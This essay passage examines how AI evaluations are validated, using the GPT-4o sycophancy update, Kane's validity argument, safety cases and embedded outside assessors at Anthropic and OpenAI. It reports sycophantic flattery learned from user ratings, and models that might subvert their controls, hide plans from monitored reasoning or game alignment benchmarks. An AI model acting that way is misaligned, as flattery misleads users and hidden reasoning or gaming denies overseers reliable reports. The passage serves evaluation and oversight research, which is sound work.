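The scores may have missed what the testers noticed because nobody had run a sycophancy test, rather than because no test could have captured it. Georgetown Law points to two public sets of sycophancy tests, and OpenAI's remedy was to add tests of this kind. An existing test might still not have been enough, because the early ones mostly measured agreement with users' claims, while this update also validated people's doubts, anger and impulses.

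The A/B test was a poor check on this fault. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings and then judged it partly by them, so a model that had learned to please people would do well in both training and the test.

The testers noticed less than we might assume in hindsight. They could tell that something was off but couldn't say what. OpenAI says that they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some of them were more concerned about the change in tone and style. A manager who acted only on those stated concerns might have adjusted the tone and launched anyway.

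We also know about this case because it went wrong. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, but it doesn't say in its account how often testers had been uneasy about one that turned out fine. Without that rate, we can't tell how strongly their unease suggests that an update is bad. Suppose 5 of 100 updates are bad, and testers feel uneasy about 4 of the bad ones and 19 of the good ones. Their unease would raise the chance that an update is bad from 5 percent to about 17 percent (4 out of 23). If they felt uneasy about 76 of the 95 good ones, the chance would stay at 5 percent, because they would flag 80 percent of both good and bad updates.

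In the more favourable case, blocking every update that made testers uneasy would prevent four bad launches and delay nineteen good ones. If the delay meant only another week of testing, that could easily be worthwhile for ChatGPT, which OpenAI estimated had 500 million weekly users at the time.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar case from the same year. The company began limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks and saw failures that its existing tests had missed. It suspended access and used what it had learned to build new tests. In both cases, people first noticed a problem in use or by hand, and then turned it into something they could count. Someone has to notice that a test is missing before anyone can build it, so explaining these failures as missing tests is accurate but unhelpful.

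### Treating an impression as a measurement

The testers' judgements also need validation under Messick's definition of a score, which covers qualitative summaries, including clinical appraisals and judgements of performance. A tester's verdict of "slightly off" is therefore a score and can mislead in the same ways as any other. OpenAI says it had not been focusing on people who use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. If its testers weren't either, their sessions left out the conversations in which sycophancy can do the most harm, which would be construct underrepresentation. Testers may also dislike a new version because they are used to the old one, which would be construct-irrelevant variance.

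Developers can reduce both problems. They can recruit testers who use the model as customers do, and have them compare the old and new versions without knowing which is which. Each tester should write down a verdict before talking to the others, because one confident tester can sway the rest.

Testers should also record what they expect to happen and how likely they think it is. The *Brier score* then measures how good they are at this. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose a tester gives a 10 percent chance of serious complaints to each of four updates that go well and 60 percent to a fifth that goes badly. The score is

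(4 × 0.1² + 0.4²) / 5 = 0.04

A tester who said 20 percent every time would score 0.16, which is worse. Five launches are far too few to tell skill from luck, so testers should also make many smaller predictions. For example, a tester might predict that the new version will praise a bad business plan more often than the old one. A colleague can check that within a day, even if the company never releases the model.

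Comparing testers' notes with later incidents is the most direct check on the testers' judgement, provided someone also looks up the warnings that no incident followed. But a developer who blocks the release of every model that worries its testers will never learn whether they were right. A small trial with volunteers would provide some of that evidence. Such a trial is reasonable for a model that testers suspect of flattery, but reckless for one they fear might sabotage the company's security.

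### Kane's four steps

After validating each piece of evidence, evaluators still have to work out how to combine a failure rate, an interview and a hunch. Michael Kane, whose approach Shepard preferred to Messick's matrix, treats the reasoning from a test to a decision as an argument with four steps. In the driving exam, the examiner turns what the candidate did into a number of faults (*scoring*). The licensing authority assumes that another examiner on another day would have counted about the same number (*generalization*), and that the result predicts how the candidate will drive alone (*extrapolation*). It then has to show that granting a licence is the right response to that prediction (*decision*).

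Each of the four steps in Kane's validity argument relies on the one before. If each step independently has a 90 percent chance of holding, all four hold only 66 percent of the time. Kane therefore wants people to spend most of their effort on the weakest step. He doesn't require the evidence for a step to be numerical.

A hypothetical developer wants to release a chatbot update to everyone and argues that it is no more sycophantic than the current version.

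1. **Scoring:** On 500 requests for advice, a judge model finds that the update endorses an unwise plan in 12 percent of replies, compared with 11 percent for the current version. People who check a sample of the labels mostly agree with them. Eight testers also spend a day with both versions without knowing which is which, and six of them independently call the update more flattering.
2. **Generalization:** The difference of one percentage point has a margin of error of about four points, so the update is unlikely to do much worse on other requests of the same kind. The testers' result is less secure. If they had picked at random, six or more of the eight would have chosen the update about 14 percent of the time.
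3. **Extrapolation:** All 500 requests are single messages, but many customers talk to the chatbot for weeks. The developer has no score for long conversations. It does have the testers' notes, in which five people wrote that the flattery grew as the conversation went on.
4. **Decision:** Releasing the update to everyone at once makes sense only if the company could notice a problem and reverse the release before it did much harm.

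Extrapolation is the weakest step. The score doesn't cover long conversations, and the only evidence that does, the notes from eight people, suggests the update is worse. A committee that gave 500 test results more weight than eight people would have missed this and approved the release. The notes are too limited to show that the update is worse, but they show that the developer needs more evidence about long conversations. It could collect a few hundred of these from volunteers and read them before deciding.

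Defenders of fixed rules can fairly object that people find weak steps in arguments they dislike and overlook them in arguments they like. A developer under pressure to launch might have dismissed the notes as anecdotes. Writing the argument before the results come in, including what would count against it, and having someone else look for weak steps can reduce this bias.

### Safety cases

Engineers in safety-critical industries have long written similar arguments, called safety cases (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). The paper defines a safety case as an organised argument, able to withstand scrutiny, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In September 2026, OpenAI outlined how it would use safety cases for frontier training runs.

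Kane's argument goes from a score to the conclusions it can support, while a safety case starts with the conclusion that the system is safe enough and works back to the evidence. Starting with the conclusion makes it harder to leave out a risk just because nobody has a test for it. If the case depends on a model not sabotaging its own training, the writer has to support that claim, and reviewers will notice if the support is missing.

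Starting from the conclusion also has a drawback, because it encourages people to collect evidence that supports it. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had widely assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown for decades.

The claims that Apollo Research plans to test at OpenAI could serve as the outline of a safety case. As Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes them, they are:

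- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their controls.
- Strong tests do not draw out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- People would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

The middle two claims depend partly on the last, so these are not fully separate lines of support. If two independent checks each miss a subversive model 20 percent of the time, both will miss it only 4 percent of the time. But if both checks rely on reading the model's reasoning, and the model leaves its plans out of that reasoning, both could miss it close to 20 percent of the time. The last claim is probably the weakest, given the evidence from Taylor and colleagues that models are becoming harder to monitor.

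### What outside assessors can see and publish

An outsider has less reason than the developer to overlook a weak step in an argument, but needs enough access to find it. Until recently, outsiders had little access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, relied solely on Anthropic's own internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it made no redactions.

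In September 2026, Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun to receive this access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can require some redactions.

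The first major result, on 5 November, was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, with about fifteen interviews and no payment. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, but would not be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

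METR provides a good example of judgement used alongside a score. One capability index gave a growth rate 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR weighed these figures with its other evidence and stated how far off its judgement might be, so later evidence can count against it.

Readers can't weigh the same evidence themselves. METR reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could disclose the redactions and describe some of what was missing. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. She also doubts alignment benchmarks, since training may have taught models to game them. Her objection to opaque judgement applies even to METR's careful report,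 because another group of experts couldn't check whether the same evidence would lead them to the same conclusion.

Access lets assessors challenge how a company applies its own thresholds. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

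OpenAI's programme followed on 16 November, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and Goodfire will study models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in December. The table compares the publication terms for three of these arrangements.

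| Assessor | Subject | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | How much AI speeds up AI research | Its conclusions. Anthropic can redact non-public information, and METR can say when it has done so. |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models subvert their controls | Two reports. OpenAI can ask to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. |
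| Transluce, at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | A report on released models only. OpenAI can ask to redact non-public information, but a board committee gets the full version. |

Transluce's pilot is the closest of these to an outside study of construct validity. Transluce's staff will have access to some of OpenAI's tests, transcripts from training, safety case documents and the raw reasoning of at least one internal model. They cannot publish results about internal-only models, which is a serious limit because the long-horizon model that surprised OpenAI in July was in internal use when it failed.

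Critics think OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise, and Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, objects that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. She says employees "tell you what you're missing". OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people it has not approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Apollo Research can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can report that OpenAI declined. That rule could easily keep a colleague's feeling that something is off out of the report, even if that feeling is the most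 useful evidence.

METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and adds that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The ties matter for validity as well as honesty, because assessors who share the assumptions of a company's employees are likely to agree with them for the wrong reasons, as judge models with the same bias do.

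These arrangements don't oblige a developer to act on an assessor's findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such work may achieve little if the findings have little influence on real decisions. The OpenAI employees who felt that GPT-4o was slightly off told the company before the launch, but it went ahead anyway.
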